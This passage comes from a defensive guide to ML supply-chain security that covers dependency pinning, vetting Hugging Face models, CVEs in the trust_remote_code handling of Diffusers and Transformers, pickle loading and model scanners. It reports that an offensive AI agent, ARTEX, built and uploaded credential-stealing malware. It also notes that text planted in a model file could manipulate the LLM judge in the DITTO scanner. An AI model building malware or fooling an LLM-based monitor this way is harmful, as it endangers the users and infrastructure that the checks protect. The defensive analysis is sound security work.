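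Refusing build scripts would not have helped against either LiteLLM attack. PyPI's report says that the March malware ran on installation, but Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, describes a malicious `.pth` file inside the wheel for 1.82.8, and the October wheels used startup files as well. The restriction is still worth having, because it costs little when wheels are available. *Use “pip install” safely* combines it with hash checking and with `--no-deps`, which stops pip from adding any package that the file doesn't list:

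```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
  --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

### The team's routine

The example team uses uv with a seven-day delay, because three days would not have covered `torchtriton`. It updates its libraries every second Monday:

1. A developer runs `uv lock --upgrade` on a machine without credentials.
2. The developer reads the changes to the lock file. Any new package name goes through the six approval questions, and any new version of an approved package gets the publisher and vulnerability checks.
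3. A second developer approves the changes.
4. The build system builds a container image from the lock file, installing only wheels, and runs a ten-minute training test in it without storage keys.
5. The team records the image's hash and changes the GPU server's configuration to use it. It keeps the previous image in case the new one fails.

No training job installs packages when it starts. If a job needs another library, someone adds it to the lock file and builds a new image.

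For an urgent patch, suppose that the team runs LiteLLM's proxy to compare its own model with commercial ones, and learns of the April flaw. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, list versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as fixed. The team first blocks outside access to the proxy, which gives it a few hours to check the new version. A developer then lifts the delay for this package alone by adding a line to uv's settings:

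```
exclude-newer-package = { litellm = false }
```

The command `uv lock --upgrade-package litellm==1.83.7` updates the lock file. The developer confirms that no unrelated package has changed, checks the publisher against the approval record, and looks inside the wheel for startup files. A second developer still has to approve the change, and the build system runs its usual test. Once the new image is running, the team restores access and deletes the exception, so that the next LiteLLM release has to wait seven days again.

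With pip, the equivalent is `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D`, but this lifts the delay for everything the command installs. The developer adds `--no-deps` and the exact version, so an urgent fix for one package doesn't bring in an hour-old release of another.

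## Choosing a pre-trained model from a public hub

Unlike a maintainer on PyPI, the owner of a repository on Hugging Face can replace a published file at any time. A program that asks for the model by name gets whatever is there at that moment. The example team therefore brings each outside model in once, in five steps:

1. Find the publisher's repository through the publisher's own website.
2. Choose one revision, which is a saved state of the whole repository, and record its identifier.
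3. List every file in that revision.
4. Leave out any code the model doesn't need.
5. Copy the approved files to the team's own storage and load the model only from there.

### Downloads and likes

The team ignores popularity at the first step because attackers can easily fake it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its genuine repository is `openai/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in a lookalike, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The lookalike had collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

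HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concludes that the repository's like and download counts were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Download counts are even easier to inflate, since anyone can use a script to download a public model repeatedly.

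The age of an account is also weak evidence. In late November 2026, the security firm JFrog uncovered a campaign that used fake game cheats to spread malware through Hugging Face and GitHub. The accounts had given each other about 340,000 GitHub stars, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts had been created the year before, but all their pages appeared on a single day.

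Popularity that has lasted for months is a better sign of safety, because other people have had time to find problems. For the same reason, a team could apply its seven-day delay to new models, which would have kept it from downloading the fake Privacy Filter. However, HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malware in six repositories under another account, `anthfu`, and these had been uploaded 13 days before the May discovery.

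### Who owns the name

The fake repository's description page copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to a genuine OpenAI document. Anyone can link to OpenAI, so the link was no evidence that the repository belonged to OpenAI. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository would be much better evidence, because an outsider can't normally add one. A developer who follows a link from the publisher's site to the hub doesn't need to compare similar names in search results.

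This check fails for models that strangers have converted or modified. Five of the six `anthfu` repositories had names containing GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. People often look for GGUF copies from third parties when the original publisher offers none, and they then can't confirm the repository through an official website. The example team downloads the original model and converts it themselves.

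Even a correct address can later lead to a different owner. An address such as `examplelab/base-7b` combines an account name and a model name. If the lab closes or renames its account and the hub makes the old name available again, a stranger can register it, create a model with the same name, and supply files to every script and tutorial that still uses the old address. The takeover of `ctx` on PyPI worked in a similar way, through an expired email domain. The developer should therefore repeat the publisher check whenever the team gets a new version from the hub.

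### Fixing the revision

Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, a version-control system. Each saved state, or commit, has an identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters that Git computes from the files and their history. `main` is a label for the latest commit and moves whenever the owner changes something. If a script passes a commit's identifier as its `revision`, it gets the same files every time, or an error if those files are no longer available. A stranger who takes over an abandoned name can't simply put different files behind the old identifier.

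Hugging Face stores changes proposed by outsiders in the same repository as the publisher's own work, so the developer should copy the commit identifier from the history of `main`, not from a link in a forum. Git computes these identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced collisions, so the team also records a SHA-256 hash of every file. A signature from the publisher would tie the files to the publisher more directly than a link on a website does.

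A malicious script is still harmful when the revision is fixed, and its behaviour can still change. The fake Privacy Filter included a script, `loader.py`, that fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site each time it ran, so the attacker could change the attack without touching the repository.

### How a repository runs code without touching the weights

The simplest way to get malicious code onto a machine is to ask the user to run it. The fake repository's instructions told people to run `start.bat` on Windows or `python loader.py` on other systems. The script printed fake training output, then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which switched off certificate checks, fetched a command and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. The final program stole browser passwords, session cookies, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It worked only on Windows,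 so it would have compromised a Windows laptop holding the storage key but not the team's Linux server. No setting in a model library can prevent this, because the user starts the script by hand.

The second method goes through the configuration. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, has built-in code for common model designs. For an unusual design, the repository can supply its own Python class and name it in `config.json`:

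```
"auto_map": {
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_base.BaseForCausalLM"
}
```

This entry tells Transformers to use the class `BaseForCausalLM` from the file `modeling_base.py`. By default the library does not import the file without the user's agreement. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` gives that agreement, and the file's code then runs with the privileges of the training job. Many model pages include this setting in their example code, so users often copy it without having read the Python file.

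JFrog reported an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to a credential stealer, which ran before the library read any weights. The attacker also hid the code in two pickle files and tried to exploit the chat template, the pattern that formats a conversation for the model.

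The stealer collected environment variables, where many teams keep their keys, and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen keys out, so ThreatRoundup advises letting model-loading servers download from the hub but not upload to it.

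JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built and uploaded the model while running on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test set off the stealer and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, renamed from `hfusr5488184` to `akashdutta1030`, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, so a scanner for malicious pickle files had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victims.

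Dataset repositories can contain code too. Older versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library could run a Python loading script from the repository to download and convert the data. Version 4.0 removed this feature in 2025, but a project locked to an earlier version still has it. Datasets without loading scripts can still be unsafe to process, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. The team inspects a dataset repository's file list as it does a model's, and prefers data stored as plain tables.

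### The gap between checking and loading in Diffusers

A team that leaves `trust_remote_code` off relies on the library to enforce that setting. Diffusers sometimes failed to do so, and *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the bypasses to one cause. The library's `from_pretrained` function worked in two stages. First, the `download` function read the configuration and stopped if the repository required custom code that the user had not agreed to run. Then the loader read the configuration again, determined which Python file to import, and imported it without another check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An attacker only had to make the second stage find code that the first had missed.

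In CVE-2026-44827, the `None.py` flaw, the two stages determined the file name differently. An attacker could base the class in `None.py` on a genuine one, so that the model worked normally and the configuration needed no change. The extra file was the only visible sign of the attack in the repository.

An attacker exploits CVE-2026-45804 by adding a Python file to the repository between two requests and swapping in a configuration that names it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the gap between the requests as about 0.5 seconds, while Zafran gives 0.3. An attacker would be unlikely to hit a chosen victim, but could repeatedly make and reverse the swap on a popular repository. If 10,000 first-time downloads were spread evenly over a day, a 0.3-second gap would catch about one victim in every 29 swaps.

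OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three further cases, covered by CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository with pipeline code from another, and the library checked the first repository's file list for code that was in the second. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder. The library did not call `download` for a local folder, so it skipped the check as well. It then ran pipeline code from the hub, or Python files in the folder itself, even if the user had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=False`.

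Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes all three CVEs. For earlier versions, the table shows how far a fixed revision and a local copy would have helped.

| Flaw | Fixed revision | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827: a file named `None.py` | Helps only if the approved revision lacks the file | Helps only if the team left the file out |
| CVE-2026-45804: a swap between two requests | Prevents it | Prevents it |
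| CVE-2026-44513: pipeline code from a second repository | No help, because it fixes only the first repository | No help |
| CVE-2026-44513: Python files in a local folder | Helps only if the approved revision lacks them | No help unless the team removed the files |

A local copy is therefore a good control only after someone has inspected it. Upgrading leaves old downloads in place, so SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-45804* advises users to delete the local Hugging Face cache and download their models again from vetted sources.

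### Related flaws in Transformers

Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in Transformers that affects users who set `trust_remote_code=True`. The library records the current commit when it reads the configuration, but in some cases it doesn't pass that commit to the function that downloads the Python code, so the function downloads the newest version. The owner of a trusted repository, or someone who had stolen the owner's account, could briefly add malicious code and have it run on some users' machines. The library prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway.

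Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw, but neither Zaban and Shani nor Infosecurity Magazine names a version that fixes it, so teams should assume it remains unfixed. A team that must run a repository's code can protect itself by setting both `revision` and `code_revision` to commits it has read. `code_revision` controls the version of the Python file.

Transformers has had other flaws in which a configuration file was enough to run code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that since version 4.50.0, the library has been able to download small compiled packages that speed up part of a model's arithmetic. In CVE-2026-4372, an attacker could put the address of such a package in a `config.json` field called `_attn_implementation_internal`, and the library would fetch and run it. The model's own repository needed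 no Python file, so its file list would have looked clean, and a local copy would have kept the dangerous field. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) gives 5.3.0 as the first fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes another flaw, in version 5.2.0, that let configuration data override `trust_remote_code` when a user loaded a LightGlue model.

In a note for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, Kemerer warns that one Transformers function saves a repository's code to disk before asking for permission to run it, and keeps it there if the user declines. A later load that the user trusts could then run the saved file. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-80047*, which appears to describe the same flaw, lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. Kemerer knew of no patch when writing, and recommends clearing `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`. The example team inspects new models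 in a temporary container and deletes the container afterwards.

### Bringing a model in

Suppose the team has chosen `examplelab/base-7b`, an invented model, and followed the link from the lab's website. A developer lists the files on a machine without credentials:

```
from huggingface_hub import HfApi, snapshot_download

repo = "examplelab/base-7b"
commit = "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567"
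print(HfApi().list_repo_files(repo, revision=commit))
```

The developer then decides what to do with each file:

| File | Decision |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | Keep, but delete the `auto_map` entry and check that no field names another repository |
| Three `.safetensors` files and their index | Keep |
| `tokenizer.json` and `tokenizer_config.json` | Keep after reading them, including any chat template |
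| `pytorch_model.bin` | Leave out, because it is a pickle copy of the same weights |
| `modeling_base.py` | Leave out, because Transformers has built-in code for this design |
| `setup.sh` | Leave out |

If the model did need `modeling_base.py`, the team would first look for another model. If no other model would do, two developers would read the file and everything it imports, and the team would run it only in a container without credentials or internet access.

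The developer puts the names of the files to keep in a list called `approved` and downloads only those. This command saves files without opening them:

```
snapshot_download(repo, revision=commit,
                  allow_patterns=approved, local_dir="base-7b")
```

The team records the commit and the SHA-256 hash of each file, with a second hash for the edited `config.json`. It then copies the folder to a part of its storage that training jobs can read but not change. The training script loads the model from there:

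```
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/models/base-7b", trust_remote_code=False, local_files_only=True)
```

The last two settings work only if the library enforces them, and the flaws in Diffusers and Transformers show that it may not. The team therefore also blocks the GPU server's access to Hugging Face at the firewall. If a configuration file names a package on the hub, the library can't download it, and the server can't upload stolen keys there.

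## Opening pickle model files

The example team could leave `pytorch_model.bin` out of its copy of `base-7b` because the repository also offered the weights as safetensors files. Some models are available only as pickle files, so anyone who wants to use one has to decide how to open it. The risk depends on what Python does while the file loads.

### How a pickle file runs

A pickle file contains instructions, called opcodes, that run on a small virtual machine in Python's pickle module. Opcodes add values to the top of a stack or take them off. Most do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or collecting values into a list. A few import a function or class by name, and a few others call one that an earlier opcode imported.

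The table follows a harmless file that prints the word "hello".

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | Reads the names `builtins` and `print` from the file and imports that function | `print` |
| 2 | BINUNICODE | Reads a piece of text from the file | `print`, `"hello"` |
| 3 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
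| 4 | REDUCE | Takes both values, calls `print("hello")` and adds the result | `None` |
| 5 | STOP | Returns the top value to the program that opened the file | Empty |

The word appears on the screen at step 4, but the program that opened the file doesn't receive the loaded object until step 5, so any check it makes on that object comes too late. In this example the program gets back `None`, Python's empty value, which would look odd. But an attacker can put the call before the instructions that rebuild a genuine model, so that the load also returns a working model.

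Pickle needs function calls because it cannot rebuild many objects from values alone. As Kellas and colleagues explain, a class can define a method called `__reduce__` that returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when it loads the file. PyTorch uses such calls to rebuild its tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, so a loader that banned every call would open almost no PyTorch models.

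A PyTorch file is normally a zip archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the pickle instructions are in a file called `data.pkl`, and the weights are in a separate folder. The weights make up nearly all of a 14 GB model, but an attacker needs only the instructions. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran shell commands when someone loaded them, and then installed a remote-control program. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, too small to hold 250 parameters at two bytes each.

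At least one attacker has used an organisation's own checkpoints in this way. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites a case in which a ByteDance intern attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints.

### How common the format remains

The 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues reported for March 2025 covers 16,661 Hugging Face repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar download threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

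The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, while Qin and colleagues confirmed each suspect file from Hugging Face's scan results or by examining it. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because only 580 of Qin and colleagues' 10,125 suspect files turned out not to need pickle. More likely, most new projects choose other formats while older pickle models stay online and in use. The figures don't show that pickle's share of the whole hub fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year.

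In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. But many repositories with a pickle file also have a safetensors copy. Those with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with a little over 400 million for those with only pickle. Most people who download from a repository containing pickle could therefore avoid opening the pickle file.

Some models with weights in a safe format also come with pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file holding the training settings. The example team leaves such files out when it imports a model, since it doesn't need another team's settings to use the weights.

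### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch opens these files with `torch.load`, which has a setting named `weights_only`. When the setting is on, PyTorch uses its own version of the pickle machine, which imports nothing during loading. At a GLOBAL opcode, it looks for the name on an approved list of functions and classes. The list covers what plain tensors need and a few ordinary containers such as `OrderedDict`. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error. The file in the table would fail at step 1 because `print` is not on the list, so the call at step 4 would never happen.

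PyTorch added the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13 in 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, turned it on by default, according to Weekly Project News. Calling code, including a library, can still override the default by passing `weights_only=False`, and code that calls Python's own `pickle.load` doesn't use PyTorch's loader at all.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the approved list would block popular models. They examined 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and compared the names in each file with the list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model used a name that the loader would reject. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the rejected names came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, so a rejection is only weak evidence that a file is malicious.

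When a model fails to load, the user gets an error message with two suggestions. One is to set `weights_only=False`, with a warning that this can run arbitrary code. People with a deadline understandably choose it because it usually works at once, and PyTorch itself recommends it for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights.

Library maintainers have often already made this choice for the user. The text-analysis library flair turns the restriction off inside its own loading function, so a user who follows the instructions never sees the error. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a study of attacks on model scanners, notes that models from Ultralytics also require users to turn it off.

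The example team sets the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on its GPU server, which turns the restriction on for every `torch.load` call, including calls in libraries whose code turns it off. An auditor should also look for `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which turns the restriction off wherever the code doesn't set it explicitly. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky calls, has a rule, *B614*, that flags unsafe uses of `torch.load` in the team's own scripts.

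The team's own checkpoints should rarely need an exception, because the team saves a state dict (a table of named tensors) instead of the whole model object. According to mikaylagawarecki, state dicts of plain tensors should load without trouble, but whole model objects now fail.

### What an added entry permits

The error message also suggests adding the missing name to the approved list. This is much safer than turning the restriction off, but the approval applies to other model files too. According to PyTorch, a file can call any function on the list, and can create objects of any listed class and set their contents. The file also supplies the arguments, so adding a function means accepting anything it might do with arguments chosen by a stranger.

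Some functions are too risky to put on the list of permitted functions, even if legitimate models use them. Qin and colleagues note that some YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use Python's `getattr` to rebuild part of the model. This function looks up an object's attribute by name. If `getattr` were on the list, a malicious file could start from a permitted object and use it to reach functions that nobody had approved.

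`add_safe_globals` allows a name for every later load in the same program, while `safe_globals` allows it only within a marked block of code. The team uses `safe_globals` so that an exception for one file doesn't apply to the next. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes another way to limit the scope, using a separate loader for one kind of checkpoint data in its Megatron training library that permits only plain containers, numbers and the parts of PyTorch needed for tensors.

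An approved list identifies libraries by name, so it protects a team only if the installed libraries are genuine. *ShadowPickle* demonstrates an attack in which a malicious package replaces a module on the list.

### Two serious flaws in the loader

CVE-2025-32434 let an attacker run commands even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Apparently, `torch.load` passed files in TorchScript, another format that can carry code, to a separate loader without applying the restriction. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025). Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw about eleven weeks before the public announcement, so teams that had updated promptly were already protected.

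Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, which version 2.10.0 fixes. In this case the approved list worked, but the loader that applied it mishandled its input. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader allowed opcodes meant for dictionaries to act on other types of object, and it did not check that the declared size of a tensor's data matched the data in the archive. A crafted file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. The flaw's severity rating is 8.8. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 30 January 2026, according to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

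A team can easily miss the second flaw. GitHub's advisory lists the affected package as `pytorch`, but people install PyTorch from PyPI as `torch`, the name used in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). A vulnerability checker that relied only on GitHub's entry would miss the flaw. Linux distributions can also lag behind. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists packaged versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable. The example team's script for opening pickle files stops if the PyTorch version is older than 2.10.0.

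No comparable flaw in the loader seems to have become public since then. The only security change in the release notes for PyTorch 2.12 concerns the project's build system, and the notes for PyTorch 2.13 have no security heading. But the documentation still warns that memory corruption may be possible, and that the setting doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading the program. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* tells users to treat models as programs. The restricted loader is a good default for files from a known publisher, but it shouldn't be the only protection for storage keys when a file comes from an unknown one.

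### Lists made from a library's own code

PyTorch uses one approved list for all models, so it rejects harmless models from libraries that define their own classes. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that makes a separate list for each kind of model. They assume that a library's source code shows what its models need, even when the program that trained and saved a particular model is unavailable.

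The user gives PickleBall the library's source code and the class of the expected model. PickleBall then works through the code as follows:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether it has a `__reduce__` method.
3. If so, it permits files to import and call the function that the method returns, and adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
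4. If not, it permits files to import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

PickleBall produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the flair library, the lists permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls.

When a model file uses a name that isn't on PickleBall's list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the object's place and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many files contain leftovers from training, such as output paths, that aren't needed to run the model. The placeholders allowed 12 flair models to load even though the list was incomplete.

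Kellas and colleagues tested 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it also gave the same output as after an ordinary load.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (Ultralytics) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
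| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

All 95 models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four libraries, so a team that uses none of them may gain little from PickleBall. A MeloTTS user would do worse with it. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle file during use, and PickleBall blocked a call in that file. Most of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models, whose files refer to the same code by inconsistent names.

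Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models, a good result against known attacks, which call obviously dangerous functions. The test is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who has read the list of permitted functions and tries to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but they don't claim that one is impossible.

PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. It made the pickle step 2.6% slower on average, with a median delay of 0.42 milliseconds, compared with a version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster, compiled version, so the real slowdown is larger, but it should still be small beside the time needed to read several gigabytes of weights. Making a list took between 9 and 30 seconds, and the user has to repeat it only when the library changes.

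PickleBall takes more work to set up. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each. They also used PyTorch's own approved list to fill gaps in the tool's analysis of PyTorch. PickleBall is worth considering for an organisation that regularly loads flair or PyAnnote models. The example team needs a pickle file perhaps twice a year, so it would spend longer maintaining the tool than using it.

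### Deciding how to open a pickle-only file

Suppose the team wants to find people's names in its training data using a fictional model, `examplelab/name-tagger`. The model's only weight file is `tagger.pt`, a 400 MB pickle file. The team considers three options, starting with the safest, and moves to the next only when the safer one fails.

A developer looks for a safetensors copy in the publisher's other repositories and asks the publisher for one. As with GGUF copies, a stranger's conversion isn't a good substitute. The developer also considers other models, because finding names in text is a common task. In this example, the publisher doesn't reply and the other models perform worse.

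**Load it with the restriction on.** The developer runs a model scanner over the file, which can reveal known malware but can't show that the file is safe. On a machine without credentials, the developer then lists the names that PyTorch's loader would reject:

```
from torch.serialization import get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint

print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("tagger.pt"))
```

This function reads the opcodes without running them. It can miss types that the file constructs during loading, so a later attempt to load the file may still fail on a name the function did not list.

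If the only name is `tagger.vocab.Vocabulary`, the developer reads that class in the installed library. Suppose it stores a list of words and does nothing else. A second developer agrees, and they permit it for this one load:

```
import torch
from tagger.vocab import Vocabulary

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([Vocabulary]):
    state = torch.load("tagger.pt", weights_only=True,
                       map_location="cpu")
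```

If the output also contains `builtins.getattr`, the developers don't add it. They go on to the last option, or give up the model.

**Load it once in isolation.** An unrestricted load may run an attacker's code, so the team chooses a place where that code would find nothing to steal and no way to send anything out. It creates a temporary virtual machine with no keys, no shared folders from a developer's laptop and no cloud role. The role matters because many cloud providers let any program on a machine request the credentials of the role attached to it. The developer copies in the model file and a container image built from the team's lock file, then disconnects the machine from the network and runs:

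```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
  -v /intake/model:/in:ro -v /intake/out:/out \
  loader@sha256:... python extract.py
```

The container has no network connection and can write only to `/out` and a temporary folder. Qin and colleagues also used an isolated container to test PyTorch files with unknown contents. A container shares its host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let malicious code escape. The container therefore runs inside a virtual machine, which limits the damage. The file loads on the CPU, which avoids giving untrusted code access to the GPU drivers.

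The script `extract.py` opens the pickle file with `weights_only=False` and saves only the tensors to `/out`, in safetensors format. Malicious code in the pickle file could interfere with the script and write anything to `/out`, so the team still treats the output as untrusted. The team copies only the expected file out of the virtual machine, checks the tensor names and sizes against the model's configuration, and opens the file only with the safetensors loader. It then deletes the virtual machine.

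If a pickle file loads on an offline machine without any suspicious activity, it may still be harmful, because malicious code can check for a network connection and do nothing without one. The team therefore never loads `tagger.pt` on another machine. It records the file's hash alongside the hash of the extracted weights, and copies only the extracted weights to the training server.

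## Scanning model files for malicious code

Before opening `tagger.pt`, the example team's developer ran a model scanner, which inspects a model file for malicious content without loading it. Scanning takes little effort, and Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. But scanners flag many harmless files and miss some malicious ones, and their error rates depend heavily on how they classify files.

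### How a scanner judges a file

A scanner must first find the pickle instructions, which are often inside an archive. It then reads the opcodes without executing them and lists every function and class the file would import. For the "hello" file described earlier, the list would contain only `builtins.print`.

Most scanners compare these names with a list. A scanner with a blocklist flags names known to be dangerous, such as those of functions that run shell commands. ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, works mainly this way. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. Trail of Bits' scanner, Fickling, flags every name that isn't on an approved list. PickleScan, the scanner built into Hugging Face, uses both kinds of list.

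A function's name alone often isn't enough to tell whether a model file is malicious. Ultralytics' YOLO models, for example, use `getattr` legitimately, but an attacker can misuse it. A context-aware scanner also checks what the file does with each function. Another approach is to train a classifier on files that people have labelled as benign or malicious.

A sandbox test loads the model file in an isolated environment and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. This can reveal an attack even if its function names look harmless, but it covers only what happened during that run. It also requires running untrusted code, so Qin and colleagues left one tool of this type out of their comparison of scanners. They did use a sandbox to settle one doubtful case, and concluded that a file in Kellas and colleagues' collection of malicious files was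 benign.

### Three scanners compared

Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The percentages in the table cover only the files each scanner could read. The last column, calculated from the published results, counts unreadable files as not flagged.

| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files passed | Malicious files flagged, of 92 |
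|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 76 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 85 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 82 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 92 |

PickleScan flagged every malicious file it could read, but it could not read seven others. All three older scanners failed on those seven, which the researchers had built using known evasion techniques. An attacker can construct a file so that a machine-learning library runs code that a scanner misses.

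PickleScan's main weakness is false alarms. In an earlier part of the study, it flagged 177 of 706 benign files (25.1%). ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms, but it couldn't read a fifth of the files and passed seven malicious ones as safe.

Fickling's result mostly reflects its default settings. The default list permits only a few of Python's built-in types, so Fickling flags almost any real model. Trail of Bits has also made a list for machine learning, based on 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. In Trail of Bits' own test, this list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the company made the malicious files by adding attack code to clean ones. A team that uses Fickling should check which list is active. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, the machine-learning list takes effect while a file loads and blocks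 any import that isn't on it.

### How DITTO uses context

DITTO examines a file in four steps:

1. It calls the library's normal loading function, such as `torch.load`, to find the pickle instructions, and intercepts them before they run.
2. It works through the instructions. When one would import or call something outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO records the operation without performing it.
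3. It removes routine steps that have no bearing on the recorded operations. On average, this cuts the record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It sends the remaining steps to a language model, which explains how the file uses each function and judges the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

DITTO reduced one malicious file from 258 steps to two, in which the file imported Python's `eval` function and used it to run text as code. For an Ultralytics model, the record showed `getattr` fetching the `forward` method of the model's own detection module and nothing suspicious afterwards, so DITTO passed the file.

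DITTO has the best results in the table, but Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark. Of the 1,051 files, 715 came from their study of the older scanners' failures, which also guided DITTO's design. DITTO would probably do somewhat worse on files its developers had never seen.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The results in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. DeepSeek's model caused 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of these false alarms, its explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker might also put text in a file to manipulate the language model into passing it. DITTO caught one such file in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would stop a determined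 attacker.

DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with 0.25 seconds or less for the others. The difference hardly matters to a team that checks a few models a month.

### A classifier that counts opcodes

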